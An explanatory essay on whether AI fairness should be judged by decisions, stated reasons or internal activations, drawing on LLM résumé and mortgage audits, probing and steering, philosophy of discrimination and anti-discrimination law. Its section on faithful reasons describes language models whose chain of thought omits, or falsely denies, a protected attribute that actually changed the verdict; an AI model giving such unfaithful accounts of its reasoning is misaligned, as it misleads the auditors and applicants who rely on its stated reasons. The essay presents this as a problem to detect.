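# Should a Model's Fairness Be Judged by Its Outputs, Its Reasons or Its Internal Representations?

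## What does it mean to judge a model by its outputs, its reasons or its representations?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of when it is fair to let machine-learning systems make or guide decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or parole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes the field as a set of debates about whether such uses are fair in the ordinary sense of the word, and adds that scholars often talk past one another because they don't say what they think fairness requires. Many of these debates concern a protected attribute, which is a characteristic, such as race or sex, whose use in decisions the law or morality restricts.

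Suppose a company gives a job description and a stack of résumés to a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. For each résumé, the model writes a few sentences of reasoning and then one word, "interview" or "reject". Karvonen and Marks (2025) built a similar test in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. Their prompt tells the model to act as a candidate screening agent and answer yes or no, either immediately or after a brief chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

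An auditor who wants to know whether the model is fair to women could compare its decisions about women and men. Under the output standard, a model is fair if its decisions meet a chosen test of equality. The auditor could instead read the model's chain of thought. Under the reasons standard, a model is fair if the reasons it states are legitimate and produced the decision. With access to the model's files, the auditor could also examine its activations, the numbers the network computes internally while processing a résumé. Under the representation standard, a model is fair only if its internal states do not contain, or do not use, the protected attribute.

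### From a résumé to an answer

A language model works on numbers, so software first cuts the résumé into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. In a transformer, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, these lists then pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the process as a running sum. In each layer an attention module carries information between positions in the text, so that the numbers for "tester" can come to reflect the words "six years as a" before it. A second module, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both modules add their results to what was already there:

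activations after layer *n* = activations after layer *n* − 1 + attention's contribution + the MLP's contribution

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) audits language models on mortgage applications. At the last position in the input, where information from the whole application has accumulated, the model turns its activations into a score for every token it could write next. The audit blocks every token except A for approve and B for deny, and the higher score is the decision. The gap between the two scores shows how strongly the model favors that decision, so an auditor of outputs can also look for bias too small to change a decision.

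When a model reasons before giving a verdict, it computes each new token from the text so far, including the reasoning it has already written. The chain of thought can therefore influence the verdict, but it is not a direct record of the model's activations. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) treats it as another output to monitor, not as ground truth about the internal computation.

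### Equal decisions

Group parity compares rates among real applicants and requires the model to select the same share of women as of men for interview. Auditors can also compare other rates. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) lists equalized odds, which requires equal true and false positive rates across groups, and calibration, which requires predicted probabilities to match true outcomes within each group. In hiring, a true positive is a suitable applicant whom the model selects, and a false positive is an unsuitable applicant whom it selects.

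A paired test works on single applications. The auditor makes two copies of a résumé that differ only in a sign of the protected attribute, such as the name "Daniel" or "Danielle", and compares the decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann take the method from a 2004 study of employers by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, and use it to create 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. Both applications in a pair have the same income, credit score and loan, but one name suggests a Black applicant and the other a white applicant.

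The paired test can be read strictly, so that no decision may change with the name, or loosely, so that changes in one direction need only balance changes in the other. If, in 1,000 pairs of résumés, only Daniel gets the interview in 40 and only Danielle does in another 40, the average difference is zero even though the decision changed with the name in 80 pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues use the loose reading. They flag an attribute when the two counts differ by more than chance would explain, according to McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results.

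A model can pass the paired test and fail group parity, or the reverse. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women have at least five years' experience. A model that interviews exactly those 80 people passes every paired test, because swapping a name doesn't change anyone's experience, but it interviews 50 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women. Now suppose another 20 women have between three and five years' experience, and a second model requires five years for men and three for women. It interviews 50 percent of each group, but it fails the paired test because it interviews Danielle, who has four years' experience, and rejects Daniel, who has the same career.

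### Legitimate and faithful reasons

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) points out that two models with identical distributions of predictions may evaluate demographic groups on entirely different grounds. For example, one model might score men on their experience and women on their schooling, and still select the same share of each.

Under the weaker version of the reasons standard, a model's stated reasons must be legitimate, meaning that they concern skills, experience or other matters relevant to the job, not sex. An auditor can check this by reading them. Under the stronger version, the reasons must also be faithful, meaning that they name the factors that produced the decision. A model that rejects Danielle for being a woman, and says so, gives a faithful reason that is not legitimate. If it instead cites "not enough experience" but accepts Daniel on the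 same record, its reason is legitimate but not faithful. An auditor could not detect this from Danielle's file alone, so checking for faithfulness also requires an experiment.

Arcuschin and colleagues combine outputs and reasons in their definition of unverbalized bias, a factor that changes a model's decisions but is not cited in its stated reasoning. They make paired versions of each application, collect the pairs in which the decision changed, and check whether the reasoning cites the factor as a justification. If it does so in more than 30 percent of those pairs, they no longer call the bias unverbalized. Merely repeating a detail from the résumé does not count as citing the factor, but a remark that sex was "not a factor" does, even if sex decided the case. The definition therefore covers silence about a factor better than false denials of its influence, and is narrower than unfaithfulness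 as a whole.

### An attribute that is absent, or present but unused

Some people object to any role for a protected attribute in a decision, whatever the result. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) describes a mild and a strict view of procedural fairness, or fairness in how a decision is made. Hiring may be unfair if changing an applicant's race would change the result or, on the strict view, if race is an input at all. Similarly, the strict version of the representation standard requires that the model's activations not contain the attribute, while the weaker version allows them to contain it as long as the model does not use it.

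To find out whether a model's activations carry information about an applicant's sex, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts an attribute from the activations. They run many résumés through the model, record the activations at one layer, and label each record "man" or "woman". A linear probe learns a weight for each number in the activations and predicts the label from the weighted sum. If it predicts well on new résumés, the activations carry information about sex.

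The probe does not show that the model uses that information. Yonatan Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes a common assumption that a linear probe reveals features the network uses, while a complex one may pick up features it ignores. Barez and colleagues argue that no probe on its own can show that a model uses a feature, since later layers may never use what the probe detects. They also warn that a probe's failure to find an attribute does not show the attribute is absent, because the probe may be too simple to find it. A very flexible probe, on the other hand, can find patterns in noise. One safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels and check how much better it does when trained on the real ones.

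Steering is a test of use. The researcher adds a chosen direction, a list of numbers as long as the activations themselves, and sees whether the output changes. A common recipe takes the average activations for one group of inputs and subtracts the average for the other:

*v* = average activations for women's résumés − average activations for men's résumés

new activations = old activations + *α* × *v*

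Here *α* sets the strength of the push. If adding *v* to the activations for men's résumés turns interviews into rejections, the direction can influence the decision. Barez and colleagues count this as causal evidence but caution that one push may disturb several features at once. The researcher may also choose an *α* that makes the push larger than any real résumé would produce. Researchers can also delete the part of the activations that lies along the probe's direction and check whether decisions change. If they don't, sex may still influence them, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

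A model can "use" a protected attribute in more than one sense. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, define bias as a mechanism in which irrelevant attributes such as gender or race inform the model's internal reasoning about a person's capabilities. They measure it in the output and in an internal expertise score, which they obtain by comparing activations for sentences typical of experts with activations for sentences typical of novices. By this definition, a model that scores Danielle lower than Daniel internally is biased even if it selects both for interview. The narrower idea of proxy use covers only a computation that both tracks a protected attribute and influences the output. Van der Wal (2026), in *Taking a Step Back*, similarly separates internal-state bias from behavioural bias, but treats them as two kinds of evidence for a single underlying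 disposition of the model.

### When a bias is unfair

A paired test or a probe can establish bias only in a descriptive sense. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean a systematic shift in decisions caused by the presence or absence of an attribute, and leave open whether the shift is inappropriate for the task. A model that prefers fluent Spanish speakers is biased in this sense. That preference is sensible for a help desk in Madrid but may be unfair for night work in a warehouse.

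Philosophers disagree about whether calling something biased should imply that something is wrong with it. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, imagines a woman whose applications to study mathematics are rejected by an avowed sexist, by an evaluator who professes equality but finds her somehow unsuitable, and by a program trained on the records of past successful students. On the functional account, which Johnson defends, all three share a bias because each gets from "woman" to "unsuited", regardless of how. A bias here is an assumption that settles a question the evidence leaves open, and it can be a good one. Human vision, for example, assumes that light comes from above, and is usually right. Thomas Kelly instead defines bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Bias*, a review of his book, Kelly also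 allows a harmless sense for things like biased coins, but Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing one.

On either account, calling a shift unfair requires a norm about what should count. If fairness means treating like cases alike, that norm must specify which similarities matter. Fuentes and Mueller call an attribute irrelevant to competence if it should not change a rational assessor's estimate once profession and education are held constant. They count race, gender and socioeconomic status as irrelevant, but not the difference between a child and an adult. The college named on a résumé is a harder case. Karvonen and Marks vary it, using historically Black colleges such as Morehouse and mostly white ones such as Emory, and acknowledge that a college may also signal prestige, region or academic focus. An auditor who found a shift there would still have to decide how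 much of it was legitimate.

A model can also be unfair without any difference between groups. If it misreads everyone's résumé equally badly, a rejected applicant has grounds for what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a non-comparative complaint, because she got less than she was due, however others fared. Legal distinctions are different again, and Chien, Zink and Chen (2025) warn in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* that fairness research often oversimplifies the two main US theories, disparate treatment and disparate impact.

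### Passing one standard and failing another

The models below screen the same 100 men and 100 women, and all of them can read the applicants' names.

| What the model does and writes | Decisions | Stated reasons | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews anyone with five years' experience, and says so | Fail group parity, pass the paired test | Legitimate and faithful | Sex present, unused |
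| Asks five years of men and three of women, and cites only "experience" | Pass group parity, fail the paired test | Legitimate, not faithful | Sex present and used |
| Applies the same double threshold, and says so | Pass group parity, fail the paired test | Faithful, but appeal to sex | Sex present and used |
| Rejects any résumé over two pages, and cites "lack of experience" | Pass the paired test | Legitimate, not faithful | Sex present, unused |

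If a model's final activations hold no information about sex, its interview rates for men and women must be equal, because the model computes its answer from those activations. Blanking out the names would not remove this information from the activations of the model in the first row, because experience is also evidence of an applicant's sex. Guessing that every applicant with five years' experience is a man and every other applicant is a woman would be correct for 120 of the 200 applicants. Taken literally, the stronger representation standard therefore forbids a model to encode even a legitimate qualification if men and women differ in how often they have it.

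## What makes discrimination wrong, and does it require a motive?

When a model passes one fairness standard and fails another, the failure matters only if the standard it fails tracks something that makes discrimination wrong. Philosophers disagree about why discrimination is wrong. Some point to what happens to the victim, which an auditor might be able to find in a model's decisions. Others point to the discriminator's beliefs, hostility or way of deliberating, and a model may have none of these.

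### Two readings of "because of"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* starts from a definition that leaves open whether discrimination is wrong. On this definition, an act discriminates against someone if it disadvantages her because of a trait she has. On the motivational reading of "because of", the trait must be among the discriminator's reasons, as when an employer counts an employee's being a woman as a reason to fire her. On the explanatory reading, her sex need only explain why she lost the job. An employer who fires everyone under five feet ten, without thinking about sex, disadvantages women because of their sex only on the explanatory reading.

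Both readings have trouble with some cases. Implicit bias can work like a reflex that never enters a person's reasoning, so it is hard to count as a motive. The usual test for the explanatory reading is whether the woman would have kept her job had she been a man. That test gives the wrong answer if she would have lost the job anyway for some other reason.

Suppose two employers, Reed and Cole, receive the same applications. Both require five years' experience, but Cole despises women and would never hire one. This month no woman who applies has five years' experience, so Reed and Cole hire and reject the same people. Both send Danielle, who has four years, the same rejection letter. A paired test, in which each employer receives the same résumé under a man's name and a woman's, could still reveal the difference, because Cole would accept the man's and reject the woman's.

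In a second version of the case, Cole reads no names and applies only the five-year rule, but he chose it because he knew it would keep most women out. Reed chose the same rule because the work is difficult. They would decide every possible application the same way, so comparing their decisions could not tell them apart.

### Harm to the victim

On the harm-based account, discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does. Its best-known defender, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, gives extra weight to harm that falls on people who are already badly off. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the harm can also accumulate. One rejection may matter little, but many rejections across a society can keep a whole group disadvantaged. It is hard to blame any one employer for this pattern, because each adds almost nothing to it. Blame is easier to assign when thousands of employers use the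 same model, because one developer's choices then shape much of the pattern.

In *Private Discrimination*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2006) reserves the word "discrimination" for treatment based on socially salient groups, meaning groups whose perceived membership affects how people interact in many settings. An employer who prefers green eyes would do little damage, because brown-eyed applicants can find work elsewhere and will think he is odd. Yet Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that salience matters morally in itself. He compares racial discrimination with a bias against anyone who has an ancestor from Inverness. Racial discrimination usually involves hatred and serious harm, but that difference is contingent. He also imagines a philanthropist who gives away all his possessions but favors one group, where even the people he favors less end up better off than if he had given nothing.

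The harm-based account supports the output standard and can be applied without a theory of the model's mind, but it does not support group parity as such. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, argues that a disadvantage in one area may be part of a distribution that is just overall. He adds that group averages hide what happens to individuals, who are the proper concern of distributive justice. An auditor concerned with harm would therefore need to know more than approval rates. For example, a lender that refuses the same share of applicants from two groups still harms one group more if the people it refuses in that group have no other source of credit.

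Critics of the harm-based account point to discrimination that harms no one. In the encyclopedia's example, a man fires a woman out of sexism and convincingly blames her performance. She finds a better-paid job, nobody ever learns his motive, and the firing makes no difference to women as a group. Most people still think he wronged her. *Harmless discrimination* (2015) concludes that the harm-based account fails to count such acts as wrong, and that even where there is harm, the account leaves out part of what makes the act wrong. *Is Discrimination Harmful?* adds that discriminatory killing is a difficult case for the account, because metaphysicians disagree about whether death makes the dead person worse off.

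Defenders can reply that the man reveals a bad character but does nothing impermissible. They can also count the loss of the first job as a harm, whatever happened later, but this threatens to make every act of discrimination wrong by definition. A third reply is that a general ban on discrimination may prevent more harm than letting people judge case by case which discrimination is harmless. This reply seems the most useful to an auditor, since it could justify forbidding a model to use sex even in decisions where nobody can show harm. But it does not distinguish Reed from Cole in the second version of their case. They apply the same rule with the same effects, so the harm-based account has to count Cole's contempt against Cole and not against his decisions.

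### Prejudice and disrespect

Other philosophers think Cole's decision is wrong because of his contempt. The legal theorist Alexander gave an early version of this view in *What Makes Wrongful Discrimination Wrong* (1992). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, he thought the wrong lay in acting on a false judgment that the victim has lower moral worth. Lippert-Rasmussen objected with a thought experiment. Suppose animals and humans have equal moral status. One experimenter falsely believes that animals matter less and performs painful experiments on them. Another knows that they matter equally and performs the same experiments anyway. The first doesn't seem more disrespectful than the second, so the false belief can't be what makes the act disrespectful. In *Is Wrongful Discrimination Really Wrong?* (2016), Alexander reviewed the explanations in the literature, including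 his own, and found none persuasive.

Arneson (2006) offers a broader account in *What Is Wrongful Discrimination?*, although he develops it within a morality of individual rights that he does not ultimately endorse. He holds that discrimination is intrinsically wrong when someone treats a person differently because of unwarranted hostility or prejudice toward people of her type. By prejudice he means a belief formed in a culpably defective way. Holding a false belief is not enough, and neither is relying on a stereotype, which he thinks everyone must do. A person who weighs evidence carefully about most people but drops those standards for Black people is prejudiced even if the resulting beliefs are true. Hatred isn't necessary, since lazily absorbing a low opinion of a group from the surrounding culture is enough.

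Two of Arneson's examples show how much this account differs from the output standard. A man pays his debt to Sally on time only because he holds an ugly stereotype about Jews and expects trouble if he is late. He treats her correctly, and better than he otherwise would have, but he still discriminates wrongfully. A doughnut shop owner announces that he will hire on a whim and then passes over the best applicants. He does not discriminate wrongfully, because no hostility or prejudice guides his choice and, Arneson argues, nobody has a basic right to have employers hire on merit.

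A language model learning from human text is much like a person lazily absorbing beliefs from the surrounding culture. But Arneson's account requires the believer to be at fault, and a model did not choose its training data. The fault more plausibly belongs to a developer who neglected to check what the model had learned, or to an employer who relied on it anyway. Under this account, an auditor would also have to do more than confirm that the model reports its reasons faithfully. A model might reject Danielle because it rates her experience as weak, and report this truthfully, even though a defective process produced the rating. The auditor would have to investigate how the model learned to rate people.

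Eidelson's *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) argues that discrimination is intrinsically wrong when it manifests disrespect for someone's personhood, which includes her equality with others and her autonomy. Respecting her as an equal means treating her interests as reasons and giving them the same weight as anyone else's. Disrespect is therefore a failure in how someone deliberates, and both of Lippert-Rasmussen's experimenters show it, whatever they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Eidelson can still count the second experimenter as worse, because he shows contempt for a status he accepts.

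In *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), Eidelson argues that one can generalize about people and still respect them as individuals, so his concern for autonomy does not rule out using statistics. Lippert-Rasmussen goes further and argues that judging people by their individual traits is not always better. An evaluator who is bad at estimating those traits may judge people less accurately than one who goes by group membership.

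Eidelson gives the reasons standard its best philosophical support, because he focuses on the considerations that influenced the decision rather than those cited in the rejection letter. In the first version, a faithful account of Cole's reasoning would reveal the disrespect. In the second, the disrespect lies in how Cole chose the rule. If he then gave the rule to a programmer, the software would contain only a five-year threshold. An auditor could inspect its decisions, explanations and internal states and still need Cole's emails to learn why he wanted the threshold.

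It is also unclear what equal consideration would mean for the software. A program that only scores résumés doesn't weigh Danielle's interests less than Daniel's, because it doesn't weigh anyone's interests. If the disrespect must occur in deliberation, only the people who build and deploy the program can be guilty of it.

### Demeaning messages and lower standing

Deborah Hellman, a legal philosopher, argues that discrimination is wrong because of the public meaning of the act, not the discriminator's state of mind. On her account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, an act can demean someone because of the history behind it, whatever the discriminator intends and whatever the effects. Firing women for being women expresses that they are not men's equals, because employers have long used sex to deny them equal status, whereas firing people for the number of syllables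 in their surnames has no such meaning. Hellman also holds that a discriminator can demean only someone they have power over. Sophia Moreau objects that a male student can demean a female classmate by keeping her out of a study group, although neither has power over the other.

A model needs no motive to take part in such an act. If a bank announced that its software requires higher incomes from Black applicants, the policy would demean them even if a programmer had added the rule by mistake. Hidden rules are harder for Hellman's account to explain, since nobody can read a message into a rule they don't know about. One response is to ask what attitude an observer could reasonably attribute to the employer, given the context. On that approach, an auditor's discovery might change how people should interpret a decision. But the approach gives little support to the strict representation standard,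 because an activation pattern that never affects a decision and that no one sees has no public meaning.

Eidelson has doubted that an act's meaning matters on its own. A tourist who repeats a foreign word without knowing it is a slur violates a convention of respect. If the word hurts nobody and the tourist was not careless, it is hard to say what was wrong with using it. If it does hurt someone, or the tourist should have known better, then the harm or carelessness seems to explain why using it was wrong. Andrea Sangiovanni replies that demeaning acts can cause a harm that exists only because of their meaning, as when a woman who loses her job for being a woman also loses recognition of part of who she is.

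Moreau thinks no single feature explains why discrimination is wrong in every case. Hellman (2020), in *Moreau's Pluralism about Discrimination*, describes Moreau's view that discrimination may unfairly subordinate people, infringe a freedom to deliberate that they are entitled to, or deny them access to basic goods. Moreau holds that each of these is enough by itself to make discrimination wrong, and that each is a way of failing to treat someone as an equal.

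A subordinated group has less power and authority than others, is censured more, and lives among practices that treat the dominant group's needs as normal. The second wrong is the loss of what Moreau, in *The Relevance of Deliberative Freedom*, describes as a freedom to decide how to live without having to treat certain traits, or other people's assumptions about them, as disadvantages. A graduate of a women's college who learns that screening software marks such colleges down loses some of this freedom even if she gets the job, because she must decide whether to leave her college off her résumé. Finally, a basic good is one that a person needs to be, and be seen as, a full participant in society. Work and credit plausibly qualify.

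None of these wrongs depends on a motive, so Moreau's account favors the output standard. But an auditor can't find them just by comparing one model's rates at one company. For instance, whether a rejection denies someone a basic good depends on whether other employers use the same software.

Critics question whether the three wrongs are distinct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several critics, including Hellman, argue that a trait weighs on someone's every decision only if people disadvantage her for it across much of her life, which means her group is already subordinate. Similarly, lacking a good that others have may be an injustice only because it lowers her standing. If the other two wrongs are wrong only because of subordination, one still has to explain why subordination is wrong, and the obvious candidates are again harm and disrespect.

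### Can a reason make an act wrong?

T. M. Scanlon's *Moral Dimensions* (2008) raises a general objection to accounts that explain the wrong of discrimination by the discriminator's state of mind. It separates whether an act is permissible from what it means that someone did it for a particular reason. Gibbard's review of the book, *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, illustrates the distinction with a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture solely for the publicity. The tyrant does what morality requires, but not for the reasons that make it required.

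Scanlon accepts that bad intentions matter. They help predict what a person will do next, and they give others grounds to blame him or to change how they deal with him. But he argues that they seldom determine whether an act was permissible. His view implies that if Reed may reject Danielle for having four years' experience, Cole may reject her too. She would have reason to think much worse of Cole and to avoid working for him, but he would have done nothing to her that Reed did not do.

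Arneson answers a similar argument by Judith Jarvis Thomson. In one of Thomson's examples, a man gives his wife what he believes is poison, but it is the medicine she needs to survive. His intention is evil, yet giving her the medicine is right. Arneson replies that there is an overwhelming reason to save her life, whatever the motive, but that many other acts are merely permissible, and a bad motive can make those wrong. A boy may keep his ice cream to himself, but Arneson thinks it wrong to keep it from his little brother out of spite. Likewise, if no applicant has a right to a job, an employer may be free to choose a white man over a better-qualified Hispanic woman, but the permission "evaporates" if he passes her over out of misogyny or racial hostility.

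Scanlon treats wrongful discrimination as an exception to his principle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Employers have wide discretion to dismiss people, and when a particular dismissal is wrong, it seems to be wrong because of the employer's reason. Garrett Cullity and Daniel Wodak try to explain why discrimination should be an exception by arguing that when people act on contempt for a marginalized group, their acts are part of what gives the group its lower standing. Alexander instead kept Scanlon's principle without the exception, which meant giving up the view that disrespect makes discrimination impermissible.

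The reply to Scanlon shows that reasons sometimes matter, since it is hard to believe that Cole's hatred of women reflects badly only on his character. It does not show that discrimination always needs a bad reason, and Arneson's own account has difficulty with cases that lack one. He imagines an employer in a society with a rigid racial hierarchy who has nothing against Black people but refuses to hire them for skilled jobs because customers will reward him for it. Arneson says that the employer acts wrongly by helping to maintain the hierarchy, but does not count this as wrongful discrimination in the primary sense. He then imagines the same society without prejudice, where everyone follows the racial rule only because they gain from it, and concludes that these people unfairly harm others but only act as though they were wrongful discriminators.

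Most victims of that rule would find the distinction irrelevant. They would lose the same jobs because of the same trait, and indifference wouldn't make the loss more acceptable to them. The case also resembles a labor market in which every employer has adopted the same biased software to save money. A hostile reason can make an otherwise permissible decision wrong, but the lack of one doesn't make it permissible to exclude people because of their race.

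### Bias without a stereotype

Even if a model has no motives, it might contain something like a prejudiced belief. Many accounts of human bias assume that a biased person holds a mental representation, such as the thought "women are bad at mathematics" or an unconscious association of the kind implicit bias tests try to measure. Gabbrielle Johnson calls this view representationalism and argues that it leaves out some possible biases. On Johnson's functional account, inferring "unsuited" from "woman" can be a bias even if no stored thought connects the two, as long as the conclusions match those a person would reach by generalizing from social group membership.

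A simple program can work this way. Suppose a university keeps a record of each past applicant's traits and whether the applicant was admitted. For each new applicant, the program finds the five most similar records and copies the majority decision. If sex is one of the traits, and past committees turned most women away, the records most similar to a new woman's will mostly be rejections. The program will then reject her even when it would have admitted a man with the same grades. The bias comes from the way the program combines the records, since no line of its code is about women's abilities and no single record contains a generalization about them.

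This gives auditors a reason to test how inputs affect decisions, since a search for a stored stereotype could find nothing in a program that behaves exactly like a sexist. It also counts against any version of the representation standard that covers only demeaning content. A version that forbids the model to use sex would still apply, because the program uses sex when it measures similarity. But the functional account covers good biases too, so it cannot establish on its own that the program is wrong. That judgment requires one of the accounts of wrongful discrimination or some other norm.

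Thomas Kelly defines bias as a systematic departure from a norm, which leaves open whether bias belongs first to a process or to its outcome. A review of his book in Public Discourse (2023) gives examples in which only one of the two is biased. A pollster who interviews people in only one small Californian city uses a biased process, but the result is unbiased if the city happens to match the whole country. An unbiased process can also produce a biased result, as when a person asks ChatGPT for a randomly generated description of a philosopher's work and gets one that greatly exaggerates its importance. Kelly's book defends pluralism, the view that very different kinds of things can be genuinely biased, so bias need not belong only to processes or only to outcomes.

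Cole is like the pollster in the first version of that case. His process is biased, but his decisions match Reed's this month because of who happened to apply. An auditor who saw only those decisions would pass him, but the audit would be no guide to what he does next month, when a woman with six years' experience applies. Conversely, a model can apply the same sensible rule to every application and still produce results that depart from some norm about who should get loans or jobs. If outcomes can be biased in their own right, evidence that the process was sound does not answer a complaint about the results.

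In *Some Surprising Truths about Bias*, Kelly argues that people can count as biased because of their social environment, even if all their cognitive processes work perfectly. He also holds that introspection is necessarily an unreliable way to find out whether one is biased. Both claims are about people, but the first has a natural parallel in machine learning. A model might learn flawlessly from the records of an industry that has mistreated women. An engineer would find no malfunction inside it, but on Kelly's view it could still be biased because of where the records came from.

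### Can a belief wrong someone?

The strict representation standard objects to what a model contains, even if that content has no effect on its decisions. The closest parallel in ethics is the claim that people can wrong one another by what they believe, apart from anything they do. Basu and Schroeder (2018) defend this claim in *Doxastic Wronging* ("doxastic" means "to do with belief"), and call wronging by belief one of the salient wrongs of racism and sexism. Basu's *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other* opens with a dinner after a conference. You are returning to your table when another diner asks why he is still waiting for the water he ordered, and you both realize that he has taken you for a waiter. It would be natural to feel that he owes you an apology, and not only for the interruption.

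Marušić and White (2018), in *How Can Beliefs Wrong?*, explain why it is puzzling that a belief could wrong someone. Whether a belief would hurt someone has no bearing on whether it is true, so the hurt seems to be the wrong kind of reason for giving the belief up. If the evidence is poor, that is already a sufficient reason to give it up, and morality seems to add nothing. The hard case is a hurtful belief with good evidence. Suppose that nearly everyone of your race in the restaurant works there. The diner's guess that you do too was then reasonable, and anyone who says he wronged you seems to be asking him to ignore the evidence. Marušić and White reply by drawing on P. F. Strawson's work on how people relate to one another as persons, starting from people's expectations about how they will figure in each other's thinking.

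*There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* rejects the claim that a belief can itself wrong someone. Someone who commits a logical fallacy has an unjustified belief and is open to criticism, but typically wrongs nobody and owes no apology. The paper also distinguishes the claim from moral encroachment, the view that high moral stakes can raise how much evidence a belief needs to be justified. Basu (2020) draws the same distinction in *A Tale of Two Doctrines*. One could hold that the diner needed better evidence because the mistake would be insulting, without holding that the belief itself wronged you.

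Another dispute is whether a degree of confidence can wrong someone. If believing that you are a waiter can wrong you, thinking it 80 percent likely might wrong you too. But if it can, morality will constantly conflict with good reasoning, because rational people adjust such estimates all the time. *Belief, blame, and inquiry* (2023) tries to avoid this result by arguing that only full beliefs can wrong someone, because forming a belief closes an inquiry, whereas updating a degree of confidence leaves it open.

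If that argument is right, the claim is hard to extend to activations, because the numbers inside a network look more like degrees of confidence than settled beliefs, and it is debatable whether they are either. Even if an internal state did amount to a belief, whether it wronged anyone would depend on its content. Registering that Danielle is a woman is not like the diner's mistake, because it is true that she is a woman and it does not demean her. An internal judgment that she is less competent because she is a woman would be a better candidate for a belief that wrongs her. The idea that beliefs can wrong people could therefore support a ban on internal stereotypes, but a ban on encoding sex at all would need a much stronger premise than Basu and Schroeder defend.

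A supporter of the strict standard can avoid this debate by appealing to risk. Information about sex that a model contains but doesn't use today might affect its decisions after an update, or when it evaluates an unusual applicant. On this argument, the information is objectionable because it may lead to harm or unequal treatment, and how much it matters depends on how often models start using information they didn't use before.

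## Does discrimination law look at effects, reasons or intent?

If a model rejects Danielle for having four years' experience, she has to show that someone broke a particular law to win a lawsuit, not just that the decision was morally wrong, and laws differ in what they forbid. American lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, which means treating a person worse because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, which means using a neutral practice whose unequal effects have no adequate justification. Lawyers in Britain and the European Union draw a similar line between direct and indirect discrimination, but they give less weight to the discriminator's intent.

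| Law | Who must obey it | Can unjustified effects break it without intent? |
|---|---|---|
| US Constitution, equal protection | Governments | No |
| Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 | Recipients of federal money | Not the statute itself, though agencies' regulations long went further |
| Title VII of the same act | Employers | Yes |
| Fair Housing Act | Landlords, sellers and mortgage lenders | Yes, under a 2015 Supreme Court decision |
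| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lenders | Disputed since 2026 |
| UK Equality Act and EU equality directives | Employers and many service providers | Yes, as indirect discrimination |

### Unjustified effects

The doctrine of disparate impact began with a case about a power station in North Carolina. Before 1965, Duke Power openly kept its Black employees there in the labor department, where the highest-paid job paid less than the lowest-paid job in the other operating departments. The company required a high school diploma for the better-paid departments, and it added two general aptitude tests on the day Title VII took effect. According to the 1960 census, 34 percent of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men.

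A federal appeals court found no racial purpose behind these requirements, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). According to the Congressional Research Service's (2025) summary of the decision, the requirements disproportionately eliminated Black applicants and had no significant relation to success on the job. White employees hired before the requirements existed were doing the same work well without meeting them.

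Congress amended Title VII in 1991 to include the theory (Greenberg Traurig, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*). A case now has three steps. Suppose Danielle sues the company whose five-year experience rule leads it to interview 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. She must first identify the practice and show that it causes a substantial disparity, which courts assess with statistical tests and rules of thumb such as the four-fifths rule. The company must then show that requiring five years' experience is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If it succeeds, Danielle can still win by showing that the company refused an alternative, such as a sample task, that would serve its needs as well and exclude fewer women.

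It may be impossible to say which part of a neural network causes the disparity, but Title VII lets a plaintiff challenge a whole decision process as one practice if she can show that its elements cannot be separated. The company's defense, that the practice meets the business necessity test, raises a harder problem. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, 2016) argues that a model built to predict some measure of job performance may pass that test almost automatically, because developers chose it for how well it predicts that measure. Much then depends on whether the measure was a good one, since a model that accurately predicts supervisors' ratings will also reproduce any prejudice in them.

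Machine-learning researchers often use "disparate impact" for any difference in outcomes between groups. Xiang and Raji (2019), in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, object that a difference only starts a legal case, because the defendant may justify it and the plaintiff may fail to find a better alternative. Disparate impact is the closest legal equivalent of the output standard, but it does not require group parity. An employer may lawfully interview men at a higher rate if the rule causing the gap is necessary and nobody can offer a good substitute.

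### "Because of", not "in spite of"

A different rule applies when someone sues a government under the Constitution. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants challenged a verbal test used by the police department in Washington, DC. Black test-takers failed it at about four times the rate of white test-takers. The Supreme Court held that this disparity could be evidence of a discriminatory purpose but could not substitute for one. It feared that a rule based on effects alone would endanger many taxes, welfare programs and licensing laws that burden poor people more than rich people.

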